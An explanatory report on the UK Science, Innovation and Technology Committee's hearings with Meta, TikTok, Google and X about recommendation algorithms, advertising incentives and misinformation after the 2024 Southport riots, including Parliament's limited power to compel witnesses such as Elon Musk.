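# Chi Onwurah's hearings with Meta, TikTok, Google and X on algorithms and misinformation

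## The inquiry, the hearings and the invitation to Elon Musk

Chi Onwurah, an engineer by training and the Labour MP for Newcastle upon Tyne Central and West, has chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee since September 2024. It is a select committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines a subject, takes evidence from witnesses and publishes recommendations to the government. The committee has since changed its name, but the old name appears in the transcripts. On 25 February 2025 and again on 24 March 2026, she and her colleagues questioned Google, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, about false and harmful content on their services. They also invited Elon Musk, who owns X, but he never formally replied.

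The hearings grew out of the Southport killings and the riots that followed. On 29 July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, a seaside town north of Liverpool. People online soon spread a false name for him and false claims about his past, including, Nation.Cymru reported, that he was an asylum seeker who had reached the UK the year before. Violence broke out across England and in Northern Ireland, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. It is hard to measure how far the false claims caused the violence, and the committee's notice of its first hearing, *21 January 2025* (2025), cautiously described the riots as "believed to have been driven in part by false claims".

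Misinformation is false information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. Someone who made up a name and posted it as fact was spreading disinformation, while a frightened parent who passed on the wrong name was spreading only misinformation.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry, "Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms", focused mostly on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user sees. But one exchange in its *Oral evidence* (2025) covered TikTok's "Others Searched For" bar, which had suggested a false name for the Southport attacker. Ali Law, who spoke for TikTok, explained that the bar generates its suggestions from what other people are typing. TikTok learned of the problem on 30 July, removed the name from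 the suggestions that evening and blocked it as a search result the next day. Law said his colleagues had been concentrating on the videos, and accepted that they should have acted faster.

The inquiry ran from 20 November 2024 to 17 October 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2025). At its first hearing, in January 2025, MPs heard from the Muslim Council of Britain, a migrants' welfare group and a Sunderland councillor, then from people who study or report on online falsehoods. The companies first gave evidence at the next hearing, Google alone in the morning and Meta, TikTok and X together in the afternoon. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that all four returned a year later, when Onwurah opened by asking whether anything had changed for the better.

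| Date | Company | Witness | Post at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2025, morning | Google | Amanda Storey | Managing director, trust and safety, Europe, Middle East and Africa |
| 25 February 2025, afternoon | Meta | Chris Yiu | Director of public policy, Northern Europe |
| | TikTok | Ali Law | Director of public policy and government affairs, UK and Ireland |
| | X | Wifredo Fernández | Senior director for government affairs |
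| 24 March 2026 | Meta | Rebecca Stimson | UK public policy director |
| | TikTok | Ali Law | Director of public policy, Northern Europe |
| | X | Wifredo Fernández | Director, global government affairs |
| | Google | Zoe Darmé | Director for trust, knowledge and information products |

### What Parliament can require of a witness

Onwurah's first question to the three social media companies in 2025 was whether big tech companies have a responsibility to be transparent and accountable before Parliament. Fernández, Yiu and Law all agreed about transparency but did not mention accountability, and Onwurah had to add that she had asked about accountability to Parliament.

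The word can mean attending when Parliament asks and answering MPs' questions, or it can mean that Parliament is able to compel attendance. Select committees get a great deal of voluntary cooperation but have very little power to make anyone attend.

Select committees invite nearly all their witnesses, usually by an email from staff, and witnesses may appear by video link, according to the House of Commons's *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022). A witness who ignores an invitation has not broken an order. Almost all select committees can also formally order a witness to attend, under their power to "send for persons, papers and records", but they rarely do. If a witness defies this summons, the committee can ask the House to make an order of its own, according to *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* in the Solicitors Journal. If the witness defies that order too,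 the House may find them in contempt and admonish them.

Even a formal summons is hard to enforce. John Benger, then Clerk of the House and its most senior official, said in the Committee of Privileges' *Oral evidence* (2019) that committees had issued one summons between 1992 and 2007 and 11 or 12 since, while hearing about 3,000 witnesses in each parliamentary session. He said a summons really means that if you stay away "we will publish a criticism of you". He had in mind Dominic Cummings, the Vote Leave campaign director, whom the House admonished for refusing to appear before the culture committee. In theory the Commons can still fine and imprison people, but Benger's colleague Mark Hutton told the same hearing that it has not fined anyone since about the 1660s or tried to imprison anyone since the nineteenth century. He doubted that any civil authority would now carry out its warrant.

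Paul Evans, who once managed the staff of almost all the Commons committees, recalled having to explain to MPs that their powers were nearly unlimited in scope but largely unenforceable. *Memorandum from Paul Evans, former Clerk of the Journals, House of Commons* calls this "occasionally a source of embarrassment". In May 2021 the Committee of Privileges proposed a new criminal offence to deal with the problem, which Evans (2021) discussed in *Will they come when you do call for them?* In the meantime, according to Hutton, reluctant people come to Westminster mostly to protect their reputations, because they want to look like fit and proper persons and few want to be seen defying an elected House.

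Committees can compel witnesses within the UK, according to White's *In contempt?*, but witnesses who live abroad are harder to compel. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the chief executive of Kraft both declined to attend, though each sent representatives. The Conservative MP Bernard Jenkin told the Committee of Privileges that he found it hard to see any remedy, least of all for American citizens, whom the United States would be very unlikely to extradite for a political purpose. A committee that takes evidence overseas can only invite witnesses, according to *Power to Sit Overseas*, an archived Foreign Office paper that draws on an older edition of Erskine May, the standard manual of parliamentary procedure.

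A committee can only invite an American billionaire living in the United States to give evidence, and complain publicly if he refuses.

### Musk's invitation

The Commons culture committee had already invited Musk in 2022 to discuss his plans for Twitter, which he was then buying.

When the inquiry opened, Onwurah said she would like to "cross-examine" Musk about how he squared his promotion of free expression with what she called his "promotion of pure disinformation". She also said she would like to make up for the government's failure to invite him to its investment summit that autumn. A few days later, she took a gentler tone in *Why I hope Elon Musk accepts my invitation to address MPs*, writing that she was not picking a fight. She said that X was among the platforms most relevant to the inquiry, that Musk was its most senior figure, and that he would be "exceptionally helpful" on algorithms,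 business models and free speech. There would be no formal summons, but she hoped a senior representative of X could come if he declined.

The press was already using "summoned" rather than "invited". The Independent used it in the headline *Elon Musk to be summoned by MPs to testify about X's role*, but used "invited" in the line beneath. On GB News's site, Saunders (2024) described threats in *Elon Musk hits back at MPs' threats to 'summon' him*. By then Musk had responded in a post on X on 20 November 2024, saying that MPs would themselves "be summoned to the United States of America" to account for what he called censorship and threats against Americans.

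He was replying to Ian Miles Cheong, a Malaysian political commentator, who had called the invitation a trap. Cheong predicted that the British would detain Musk at the border, demand to see his phone and charge him under counter-terrorism laws when he refused. Select committees have no power to do any of this. Even if this one had issued a summons, which Onwurah ruled out, the most it could have threatened was a reprimand like the one Cummings had disregarded.

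The formal invitation went out in December, according to The Independent's *Senior Labour politician questions Elon Musk's 'reluctance' to appear before MPs*. If that date is right, Musk's one known response came before the invitation and was a reaction to news coverage and another man's prediction. The paper reported in January 2025 that he had still not officially replied. At the time, he was posting constantly about British politics. He had suggested that the King dissolve Parliament and accused ministers of complicity in the grooming gangs scandal, allegations the paper called baseless. Onwurah told the Sunday Mirror that Musk had "no qualms" about using X to comment on all kinds of things about Britain but seemed "reluctant to actually come and talk to us". She said the committee would be open to travelling to him if he paid for the flights.

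On 25 February 2025, Onwurah told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it had invited Musk "but he did not respond formally", and then welcomed Fernández.

### The people who came instead

To their credit, X, Meta, TikTok and Google all sent representatives in both years without being summoned. Law said the 2025 hearing was TikTok's twelfth select committee appearance in its five years in the UK. At the end of that session, Onwurah told the three afternoon witnesses that by coming they had supported accountability to the British people through Parliament.

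On 14 January 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee, which was studying foreign disinformation campaigns, invited X to give evidence on 2 February. X replied on 28 January that "we must respectfully decline to provide a witness", citing its current work with regulators. Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence with the Government Affairs Department at X* (2026), a summary of the letters, gives this wording, and the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Correspondence with the Government Affairs Department at X* (2026) confirms both dates on Parliament's site. Meta also declined the session but offered a written submission, as Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from the Director of UK Public Policy at Meta* (2026) shows. TikTok accepted but suggested meeting in private so that it could discuss its detection methods.

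All three companies then appeared in public on 9 March. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the chair, Emily Thornberry, described her staff's search for someone at X in Britain to talk to. They had found one person on maternity leave and another contact who sounded so robotic that they doubted it was a person. Fernández said the second contact was a shared email address. Onwurah, attending as a guest, said her committee had also looked for a British representative and had found "not one who was willing to speak to us". Fernández, then head of Americas, called his title ceremonial, said X ran "a lean global team", and told Thornberry to bring her concerns to him. He appeared before Onwurah again fifteen days later.

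Whether someone in Fernández's position was an adequate substitute for Musk depends on what the MPs wanted to know. Parliament's guidance normally lets organisations choose who represents them, and Onwurah had said in advance that a senior figure from X would be acceptable. Fernández was useful on how X's systems work. He described step by step how X selects posts for a user's feed, and how users write and rate the corrections that appear under posts.

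Fernández was much less helpful when MPs asked him to judge specific posts. Paul Waugh, a Labour MP, read out a post by the influencer Andrew Tate saying that rape victims "must bear some responsibility", and asked whether X would allow it now. Fernández called this a hypothetical. Waugh replied that Tate had written it, and asked for Fernández's view. "I am not a safety professional," said Fernández. "It is not what I do, day to day." He gave the same reason when Emily Darlington, another Labour MP, read out a post calling for the prime minister to be shot. She also quoted an account that had told her she would hang, and asked for an assurance that X would remove it. He promised only that his colleagues would review it.

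This was not unique to X. Law told the same hearing that he was "not a trust and safety professional" and later that he was not a technical person. Six of the eight appearances in the table were by people whose job is public policy or government affairs, which involves dealing with people such as MPs. Companies can send someone who works more directly on the subject. Storey, Google's witness before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2025, ran trust and safety for a whole region. David Agranovich, Meta's witness before the Foreign Affairs Committee, had helped write the company's policy on covert influence networks. When an MP asked how many Meta had taken down, he could immediately answer that it was more than 250, from more than 70 countries. Fernández had no such figure for X. But a witness who knows one product may not know another. In 2026 Darlington asked what film-style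 age rating YouTube Kids would get, a question she said she had been asking for a year. Darmé, who works on Google's search and maps products, did not know.

It is reasonable to argue that Musk's absence matters little. Jenkin argued this about Cummings, saying that the culture committee had exchanged plenty of letters with him, and that a hearing would have entertained Cummings but been less worthwhile for the MPs than they hoped. The same might well have been true of a hearing with Musk. Chris Bryant, a Labour MP who sat beside Jenkin at the 2019 hearing, disagreed, saying that constituents expect MPs to question whoever runs the big corporations. He gave the example of Rupert Murdoch, who met prime ministers regularly but came before a select committee only after the phone-hacking scandal had broken.

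Bryant seems to have the stronger argument, because Onwurah first said she wanted to ask Musk about his own posts and how he reconciled them with his principles. Fernández could not answer that, and he acknowledged this in 2026 when he said that Musk takes part in the public conversation "individually" and that "I am not here to represent his particular views of the world".

### Who decides

In March 2026 the Conservative MP Kit Malthouse asked each of the social media companies in turn who makes the decisions, another question that a representative ought to have been able to answer.

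Malthouse began with X. He said its chief executive had left the previous year, which made Musk chief executive in practice. Fernández replied that a safety team enforced the rules. When Malthouse asked where the team's instructions came from, Fernández said there were written policies. Asked who devised them, he mentioned the safety team again, then engineering leaders who work with safety leaders. Malthouse said that Fernández himself presumably had no decision-making role, and Fernández replied, "Right." Malthouse then asked whether the teams operated autonomously. Fernández said they worked with "our leadership on key decisions". Asked who that was, he said, "I think we all understand who the owner of the company is." Malthouse asked whether Musk was directly involved in producing the policies, and Fernández answered, "Yes, as any leader of a company would be."

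Malthouse took this to mean that decisions about X's algorithms went up to Musk, which is slightly more than he had been told. Earlier he had asked whether a change to the algorithm to amplify messages of a particular political flavour would go to Musk for decision. Fernández had said no, and that Malthouse might be confusing Musk's personal use of X with the running of it. Fernández never withdrew that answer. He confirmed the owner's part in the policies and the general proposition that in a company decisions "come down to one person". The two answers are hard to reconcile, and Musk is the obvious person to clarify them.

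Meta answered faster. Stimson pointed to the oversight board, a group of outside experts who review Meta's policies and enforcement, and to an internal policy forum that also consults outsiders. But she said "the CEO is ultimately responsible". She said that Meta's loosening of its content rules in January 2025 would have gone through that process. Malthouse also claimed that Zuckerberg had used his voting control to block a shareholder proposal for a board to strengthen accountability, and asked why. Stimson said she could not speak to that decision.

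Law named TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, as "the ultimate decision taker". The global head of trust and safety reports to Chew, who must approve changes to the content rules. The arrangement differs in the United States, where a new joint venture licenses TikTok's recommendation algorithm and trains it on American data. When Malthouse asked whether the underlying software was still the same on both sides of the Atlantic, Law replied, "Broadly, at the moment."

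Towards the end of the session, Malthouse complained that the judgement, or the prejudice, of "three rich, powerful men" reaches every home every day. He excluded Google, telling Darmé she was in a slightly different position. Law replied that the Online Safety Act, a 2023 UK law that places safety duties on online services, sets governance requirements, and that a range of experts at TikTok make safety decisions collectively. Malthouse asked the three companies to write to the committee with anything they had done to limit the influence of the men at the top. Onwurah raised the same concern as she closed the session, and told the witnesses she expected to see them again within a year.

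## Amplification: what the algorithms promote and who earns from it

A company that hosts a post makes it available to people who look for it. Amplification is when the company recommends the post to people who weren't looking for it. The company can also share advertising income with whoever wrote the post, which gives that person a reason to write another. MPs and witnesses often didn't distinguish between hosting, recommending and paying, although a company can have a good defence for one and a poor one for another.

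When the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Meta in February 2025, Onwurah distinguished between hosting content and recommending it. Darlington had read out examples from leaked guidance on Meta's new rules, including a statement that immigrants are filthy. Yiu replied that people already have such conversations in public and in newspapers, and that Meta had been suppressing them too aggressively. Onwurah told him that Meta was "promoting, pushing and amplifying those statements". She said this was different from a conversation in somebody's home because people would see the statements in their feeds.

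She was right about the difference, since someone who says something vile in the kitchen reaches only the people there. But Yiu was defending a rule about what users may post, and a company can permit a statement while showing it to hardly anyone. Yiu didn't address how widely Meta's feeds would circulate these statements.

The companies can host a post without recommending it. Fernández said that X keeps some hateful posts out of recommendations and search, and stops people replying to or sharing them. TikTok takes a video out of its main feed while fact-checkers assess it, Law told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2026. At the same hearing, Stimson said that Meta had left up a fake video of the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to another party, but had labelled it and ranked it lower, which can cut engagement by 80% to 90%. Onwurah repeated that figure in a letter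 to ministers of 29 April 2026, which Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State* (2026) summarises. The figure supports her argument, since a company that can cut a post's engagement that far has a great deal of control over what people see.

### How X and TikTok choose what to show

X's users publish about 500 million posts a day. According to Fernández, X first picks roughly 1,500 that might suit a particular user, based on that person's interests and the communities they follow and engage with. It then ranks these by relevance and removes any it has restricted under its rules, along with sensitive material the user has chosen not to see. Finally, it adds advertisements, except for subscribers to its most expensive tier.

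X also sells a little amplification directly. It ranks paying subscribers' replies to other people's posts higher, and those who pay more get a bigger boost. Darlington spoke as if the algorithm boosted paying accounts generally, but Fernández had said the advantage applied to replies.

Onwurah had seen a presentation on the parts of the algorithm that X published in 2023. She described a network of a billion nodes, with up to 100 billion connections between users, posts and adverts, and said X runs it five billion times a day. She thought X was building a "digital twin" of each user to target content and advertising at them. If so, she argued, X must also be responsible for the misinformation it targets at them. Fernández responded by explaining the selection process. When she repeated the point, he said, "Yes, and that was why we created community notes."

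Her argument has a gap, because X may be able to tell from its data that a user will stop to read a rumour about a murder, but not whether the rumour is true. Still, X chose to build a system that delivers whatever holds a person's attention, and it could foresee that some of this would be false. It therefore seems reasonable to hold X responsible for delivering a falsehood even when it could not have known that particular claim was false.

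Fernández's "Yes" conceded less than it seemed to, because Onwurah had asked about X's targeting and the remedy he offered, community notes, doesn't change it. Community notes are corrections that users write. He told the same hearing that a note has no effect on a post's reach, only on whether its author can earn from it, though he cited research finding that people are less likely to share a post once it has a note.

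TikTok depends even less on whom a user follows. Law called its system a "content graph" rather than a social graph. TikTok shows someone a video and records whether they watch for a long time, share it or comment. If they seem to like it, TikTok finds a cluster of users who liked the same video and shows them other videos that the cluster enjoyed. It uses each reaction to refine its next choice. New users, who have no history, usually start with TikTok's most popular videos.

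Darlington had found an unlabelled AI-generated video of Keir Starmer jumping into a boat full of migrants. It had 2.8 million views, and she asked whether it could have got so many without a boost from the algorithm. Law explained the clusters and said he could not comment on that video. His explanation suggests that it could not, since most people on TikTok scroll through videos that the algorithm picks, and it is hard to see how else a video would find an audience of that size. He also said that TikTok reviews videos again as they pass certain levels of popularity, so this one should have been checked several times.

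Onwurah described TikTok's "Others Searched For" bar, which suggested a false name for the Southport attacker, as putting things into people's feeds. Law corrected her, saying the suggestions appear when someone uses the search function. She accepted the correction but pointed out that TikTok was still suggesting something the user had not asked for. When she asked whether TikTok would change the algorithm or just respond faster, Law talked about faster moderation. He said an algorithm that completes a sentence from what other people are typing is "not necessarily harmful".

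That is true of most searches, but during a crisis people search for a rumoured name, the name becomes a suggestion, and more people search for it. Onwurah had a relevant figure from that morning's session with Google, although she did not use it against TikTok. The Antisemitism Policy Trust, a charity, had told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that searches for "Are Jews evil?" fell by 10% when Google stopped suggesting the phrase. If that is right, suggestions create some of the demand they are supposed to reflect. X had a similar problem after Southport, when the false name appeared in its list of UK trends, according to the committee's inquiry report, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025).

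### Did the companies profit from the riots?

Early in the 2025 session, Onwurah asked the three social media companies whether they had profited from the riots. Law said TikTok had not, and Fernández said he "wouldn't say that we profited". Yiu said "categorically, no", but he went on to say only that Meta did not want the content.

Towards the end she returned to argue that the companies must have made money from the rise in activity after the attack, because they depend on advertising and advertising income follows activity. She supported this with figures for each company, having given similar ones for Google that morning.

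| Company | Stock market value, according to Onwurah | Revenue | Share of revenue from advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $2.2 trillion | Not given | 87% |
| Meta | $1.5 trillion | $164 billion | 98% |
| X | $9.4 billion | $2.9 billion | 90% |
| TikTok | None (privately owned) | $18.5 billion | 80% |

Some of these figures need care. X was privately held, so its $9.4 billion was a valuation, not a stock market price. The committee's report later put advertising at nearly 78% of the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Onwurah also said that TikTok made $15 billion in profit on its $18.5 billion. That would leave $3.5 billion for all its costs, and Law had just told her that TikTok was spending $2 billion on safety.

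None of this damages her starting point. Yiu agreed that Meta was "an ads business", and Law accepted the 80%.

Law disputed the link between activity and income. He said TikTok places adverts between videos rather than at the start of a particular one, and users can flick past them, so a video with a huge audience does not directly earn TikTok a huge sum. He added that TikTok pays creators through a separate scheme with quality requirements. This is a fair answer to the claim that TikTok earned money each time someone watched a riot video, but a person who spends an extra hour scrolling during a riot still passes more adverts, whichever videos they appear between. Law himself said that TikTok wants an environment people "continue to return" to.

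Law said that TikTok sees an uptick in activity during the Euros football tournament and saw one during Taylor Swift's tour, which suggests that big events bring people in. The committee's report says that false or unfounded claims about the Southport attacker received 155 million impressions on X in the days after the attack. That figure doesn't measure whether people spent more time on X overall, since some would otherwise have been reading about something else there.

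Yiu mainly replied that neither users nor advertisers want harmful content, and that Meta had removed tens of thousands of posts. "You may not have wanted to, but you must have done," Onwurah told him, and he cited the removals again. Only Fernández seriously challenged her conclusion, by saying that advertisers commonly pause during a crisis. If enough of them stopped buying ads, X could have lost money even while it was busier than usual.

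Anyone with X's accounts could easily check that. Darlington asked whether advertisers had paused after Southport, and Fernández said that a pause had been "widely reported". Onwurah asked him to send the figures, and he said, "Okay." X answered the committee's follow-up questions on 10 April 2025 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from X, Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session*, 2025) but never supplied the figures. According to the committee's report, X refused to disclose further details, calling information about its customers "sensitive business information". A year later, Samantha Niblett, a Labour MP, asked how much X earned from British users under 18. Fernández (2026), in *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, replied in one line that the information was business sensitive.

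The best outside estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which studied five accounts that posted harmful or misleading material during the riots. Those accounts drew 38.9 million advertising views on X in the week after the attack, which Onwurah rounded up to 40 million. The group estimated that these views could have earned X £27,976 a day in advertising revenue. In the hearing, Dr Allison Gardner, another Labour MP, mistakenly quoted roughly that sum as the far-right accounts' own earnings. The sum is small for X, about 0.5% of its average daily revenue on Onwurah's figures. Only part of it could be income from the riots, because these accounts would have attracted some adverts in an ordinary week.

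Onwurah's "must have" was therefore too strong. The committee's report said only that the companies "may have profited". The committee was more confident that the companies' business models reward the spread of damaging content, and it could draw on people who know the advertising trade to support this.

Three weeks after the companies appeared, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard from Karen Middleton, a marketing lecturer at the University of Portsmouth, and Phil Smith, who runs ISBA, a trade body for large British advertisers. Middleton gave "an emphatic yes" when asked whether these business models encourage harmful content. She said that people linger over things that enrage them, and that an algorithm built to increase engagement cannot distinguish harmful content from harmless content. Smith agreed with qualifications, saying that most engaging content, such as cat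 videos, is harmless and that the big companies had invested heavily in moderation.

Smith supported the companies' claim that big brands object to appearing beside harmful material, and said these brands had pressed for more control over where their adverts go. But he also explained why this puts limited pressure on the companies. It is very hard for a brand to leave a service that so many young people use, particularly while its competitors stay. His organisation represents about 200 of the biggest advertisers, whereas some 3.5 million small and medium-sized businesses advertise in the UK. Many of the millions who buy adverts on Meta and TikTok care mainly about whether people respond, and have no well-known brand to protect.

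Large brands had pushed for common standards through an alliance that closed in August 2024, after X sued over it. Smith agreed with Onwurah's suggestion that an imbalance of power limited what advertisers could ask for. So respectable brands do dislike this content, as the companies said, but the companies were wrong to imply that this removes the incentive.

In 2026, Kit Malthouse cited a BBC report on internal Meta documents, in which someone had written that the financial incentives created by Meta's algorithms did not appear to match its mission. Stimson replied that the documents were several years out of date and Meta had since changed its algorithms.

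### Channel3Now and Google's advertising

The website Channel3Now published a false name for the Southport attacker and falsely claimed that he was a Muslim migrant. The story spread through social media, but anyone who clicked on it went to the website, which could carry its own adverts.

Smith considered this the murkiest part of the business. Advertisers who buy space on Facebook deal with Facebook, but those who buy space across the open web usually go through a chain of intermediaries, some acting for buyers and some for the websites, with automated auctions in between. ISBA found in 2021 that an average campaign ran on 9,000 websites. A respectable company can easily end up funding a site it has never heard of, and some sites exist only to collect that money. Onwurah said Google held about 90% of the market on the sellers' side.

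On 25 February 2025, Onwurah told Google's Amanda Storey about an unpublished report by Check My Ads, a non-profit group that monitors online advertising. The group had evidence that Channel3Now claimed to be earning money through Google and another advertising company, Ezoic, when it published the false story. Storey had not seen the report. She said that earning money from such material was "absolutely not acceptable" and would break Google's policies, and that she would look into it and reply in writing. She then said that viral social media posts were echoed on the sites Google works with, and Onwurah reminded her that Channel3Now was itself a website.

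Darlington asked for an example of a British site that Google had withdrawn advertising from. Storey couldn't think of one, but said Google had cut off 395,000 publishers worldwide, according to its latest report. Later she said that Google was "not particularly implicated" in Southport. Darlington found this hard to reconcile with what Storey had just heard, and asked for Google's internal review of the episode. Storey said she would see what Google could release.

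Onwurah worded her allegation carefully. A website's claim to earn money through Google gives good reason to suspect that it did, but doesn't establish which adverts ran beside the false story or how much they paid. LBC's *Google accused of ‘monetising’ website linked to Southport misinformation* (2025) went further than Onwurah by describing the website, or its misinformation, as having "sparked" the riots.

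In April 2025, Google replied in writing to a letter the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had sent on 20 March. Parliament published the reply on 29 April as *Correspondence from Google, Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session* (2025). In July the committee concluded that the digital advertising market had encouraged people to create this kind of content during the unrest, and called for regulation.

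The sums may well be trivial for Google. When Paul Waugh asked about adverts on a website that hosted child abuse images, Storey put the earnings at two or three dollars. But a site's owner may have no other income, so even small sums can be the reason somebody publishes a false story quickly.

### Does X's feed favour the right?

By March 2026 the MPs had turned from the revenue from X's algorithm to the politics it promotes. Adam Thompson, a Labour MP, reminded Fernández that he had been unable to tell the Foreign Affairs Committee whether X tests its algorithm for political bias. Fernández now replied, "We do not test specifically for political bias, no," and said he knew of no plans to start. He nevertheless called X "politically agnostic".

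Darlington then cited research by Monash University and an experiment in which Sky News set up left-wing, neutral and right-wing profiles on X. She said X showed the neutral profiles twice as much right-wing content as any other kind, the left-wing profiles an even split, and the right-wing profiles overwhelmingly right-wing content. She asked whether X would now review its algorithm.

Fernández replied that anyone could read the code, and that it takes no account of political inclination. But an algorithm with no political setting can still produce a lopsided feed if it rewards engagement and one side's posts get more of it. He also objected that the Sky News study had "no control period to compare against". A control period would matter if Sky News had been trying to show that the feed had changed, but Darlington was comparing different profiles with one another. That comparison lacks a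 measure of what people on X were posting. If right-wing users post more, a neutral feed would contain more of their posts.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. They found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional news organisations. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on some issues, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the algorithm.

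The study supports Darlington's account more than Fernández's, and the chronological feed provides the comparison that the Sky News experiment lacked. It doesn't show that anyone at X intended the result. Because it predates the algorithm overhaul that Fernández described in 2026 and involved Americans, British users today may see something different, which X could test for but does not.

Outsiders can do some of this work without X's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing participants fewer posts hostile to the other party made them feel slightly warmer towards it, and showing them more made them feel slightly colder. The study did not test whether X leans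 left or right.

### What researchers can see

In 2026, Onwurah asked all four companies how outsiders could check what they told her. Each described a generous system, but she said researchers were telling the committee something different.

Zoe Darmé said that Google had a tool for studying its search results. When Onwurah asked whether it was free to any academic, Darmé replied, "Yes, that is correct." Google (2026) described more restricted access in its letter of 28 April. Its main Researcher Programme, which covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, is for academics at non-profit institutions based in the EU, which excludes British universities. Google also offers a YouTube programme to eligible academics worldwide, and a separate search tool to "approved researchers" rather than to any academic.

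Fernández told Onwurah that she could use X's data service to count how often an offensive word had appeared, but he didn't mention the price. In his letter of 24 April, he wrote that access is "pay-per-use", with costs that rise as researchers use more data. He presented this as an improvement on the old pricing, which had made small studies difficult. X publishes its recommendation code and community notes data for free, but the code only shows how X ranks posts. To find out what millions of people saw, a researcher also needs the posts and the viewing data.

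About 1,000 researchers worldwide were using TikTok's data service, up from more than 600 the year before. Law thought this showed how open the service was, but Onwurah disagreed and asked how many people use TikTok. Law said it has 30 million monthly users in the UK alone. Stimson said that Meta had published 22 explanations of how its systems work and offers datasets to researchers. Onwurah observed that Meta chooses which datasets to offer.

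In her April letter to ministers, Onwurah wrote that access to data was necessary, but that the lack of it "should not delay swift action" on known problems.

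## Harmful content: what the companies allow, label or remove

Some content is illegal, and some is legal but breaks a company's own rules. The companies call anything that breaks their rules "violative", whether or not it is also illegal. Much more content breaks neither the law nor the rules but may still do harm. MPs and witnesses failed to address each other's points most often when they discussed this third kind.

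In 2025 Emily Darlington read out parts of Meta's leaked guidance and said she did not think the statements complied with UK law. Onwurah wasn't sure. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Ofcom, the communications regulator, would expect Meta to take the statements down if they were illegal, and that spreading them "industrially at targeted communities" was still a problem if they were legal. A year later George Freeman asked Google about a fake video that disrupts democracy. Zoe Darmé replied that YouTube would remove it if it was "violative", and Freeman told her he had not used that word.

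### Violent and racist posts on X

The account that told Darlington she would hang was replying to a post about her petition to save a local post office. X's rules forbid expressing a desire for violence, and X had received a report of the reply, but it was still up three months later. The same account had gone on to post abuse of Jews and Muslims and to predict the Ukrainian president's death. Fernández called the comments abhorrent and said free speech did not make them acceptable.

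Two other posts are harder to classify. During the riots, paying subscribers posted videos and named hotels in Peterborough and Gateshead that they said housed illegal immigrants. Darlington said protesters could learn from the posts where to go. Naming a hotel might ordinarily be just local news, but it can direct a crowd during a riot, so moderators have to consider current events as well as the content of a post.

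Darlington also read out Andrew Tate's accusation that Labour covers up rape, and a post making a similar accusation against the Labour MP Jess Phillips. She asked whether each was true, and Fernández said he was not in a position to evaluate them.

Paul Waugh asked why X had readmitted Tate and the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Fernández said that after Musk bought the company in late 2022, it ran an amnesty in which suspended users could apply to return unless they had broken the law. Waugh said that Robinson had used his account during the riots to encourage people to join in. Fernández couldn't comment on that post, but he had brought five examples of community notes on posts about Southport.

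Meta and TikTok still ban some of these people, but Freddie van Mierlo, a Liberal Democrat MP, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2026 that banned influencers were still earning money from clips. Ali Law replied that TikTok bans the person's accounts but judges other people's clips individually, since some come from Louis Theroux's documentary about these men.

Fernández defended X in general terms, saying that free expression is fundamental to democracy and that X aims to protect it within each country's law. He quoted the Online Safety Act's requirement that companies have regard to free expression. X also holds that it should not decide what is true. This is a respectable reason for leaving up a disputed opinion about immigration or Islam, but it doesn't justify leaving up the reply to Darlington, which X had already decided to forbid.

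### Meta's looser rules

Meta announced its new approach on 7 January 2025 in "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes", a post by its executive Joel Kaplan (cited in Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026). According to leaked guidance, Meta would now permit sweeping claims that black people are violent, Jews are greedy and trans people are mentally ill.

Chris Yiu said Meta was responding to years of feedback that it suppressed too much debate, and that it wanted to make fewer moderation mistakes. It had revised its standards many times over two decades as society changed. He accepted that some of the changes were hard for the affected communities to hear, but said there should be space for challenging conversations. Meta would still remove incitement to violence and threats of imminent physical harm.

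Meta's strongest argument is that a company checking an enormous number of posts will wrongly remove many, and that its users can do little about it. But the MPs were asking about particular statements, and Yiu kept defending debate on the topics. Newspapers argue about immigration and gender, and Meta can allow that debate without permitting people to call immigrants filthy. Darlington asked whether the statements she had read were now acceptable, and Waugh asked whether it was really a matter for debate that Jews are greedier than Christians. Yiu didn't answer yes or no to either. Onwurah told him he was "effectively" confirming the leak, a reasonable inference since he had refused to deny it.

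### Two fake videos

The unlabelled AI video of Keir Starmer and the migrant boat had 244,000 likes and 122,000 shares when Darlington raised it in 2025. She said the account had posted similar videos.

TikTok's rules required users to disclose realistic AI scenes. They banned such videos of private individuals but were somewhat looser for public figures. A separate rule banned misinformation that could cause "significant harm". If the Starmer video was realistic enough to need a label, it broke the disclosure rule. It less clearly broke the misinformation rule, because Darlington herself said it was clearly AI, and many viewers may have taken it as a crude joke. A label would have removed most of the deception, but not the hostility to migrants.

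TikTok automatically labels videos made with its own tools. To label videos made with other companies' tools, it was relying on hidden data attached to the file, which Law called a work in progress. By 2026 it could also detect invisible watermarks and had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos.

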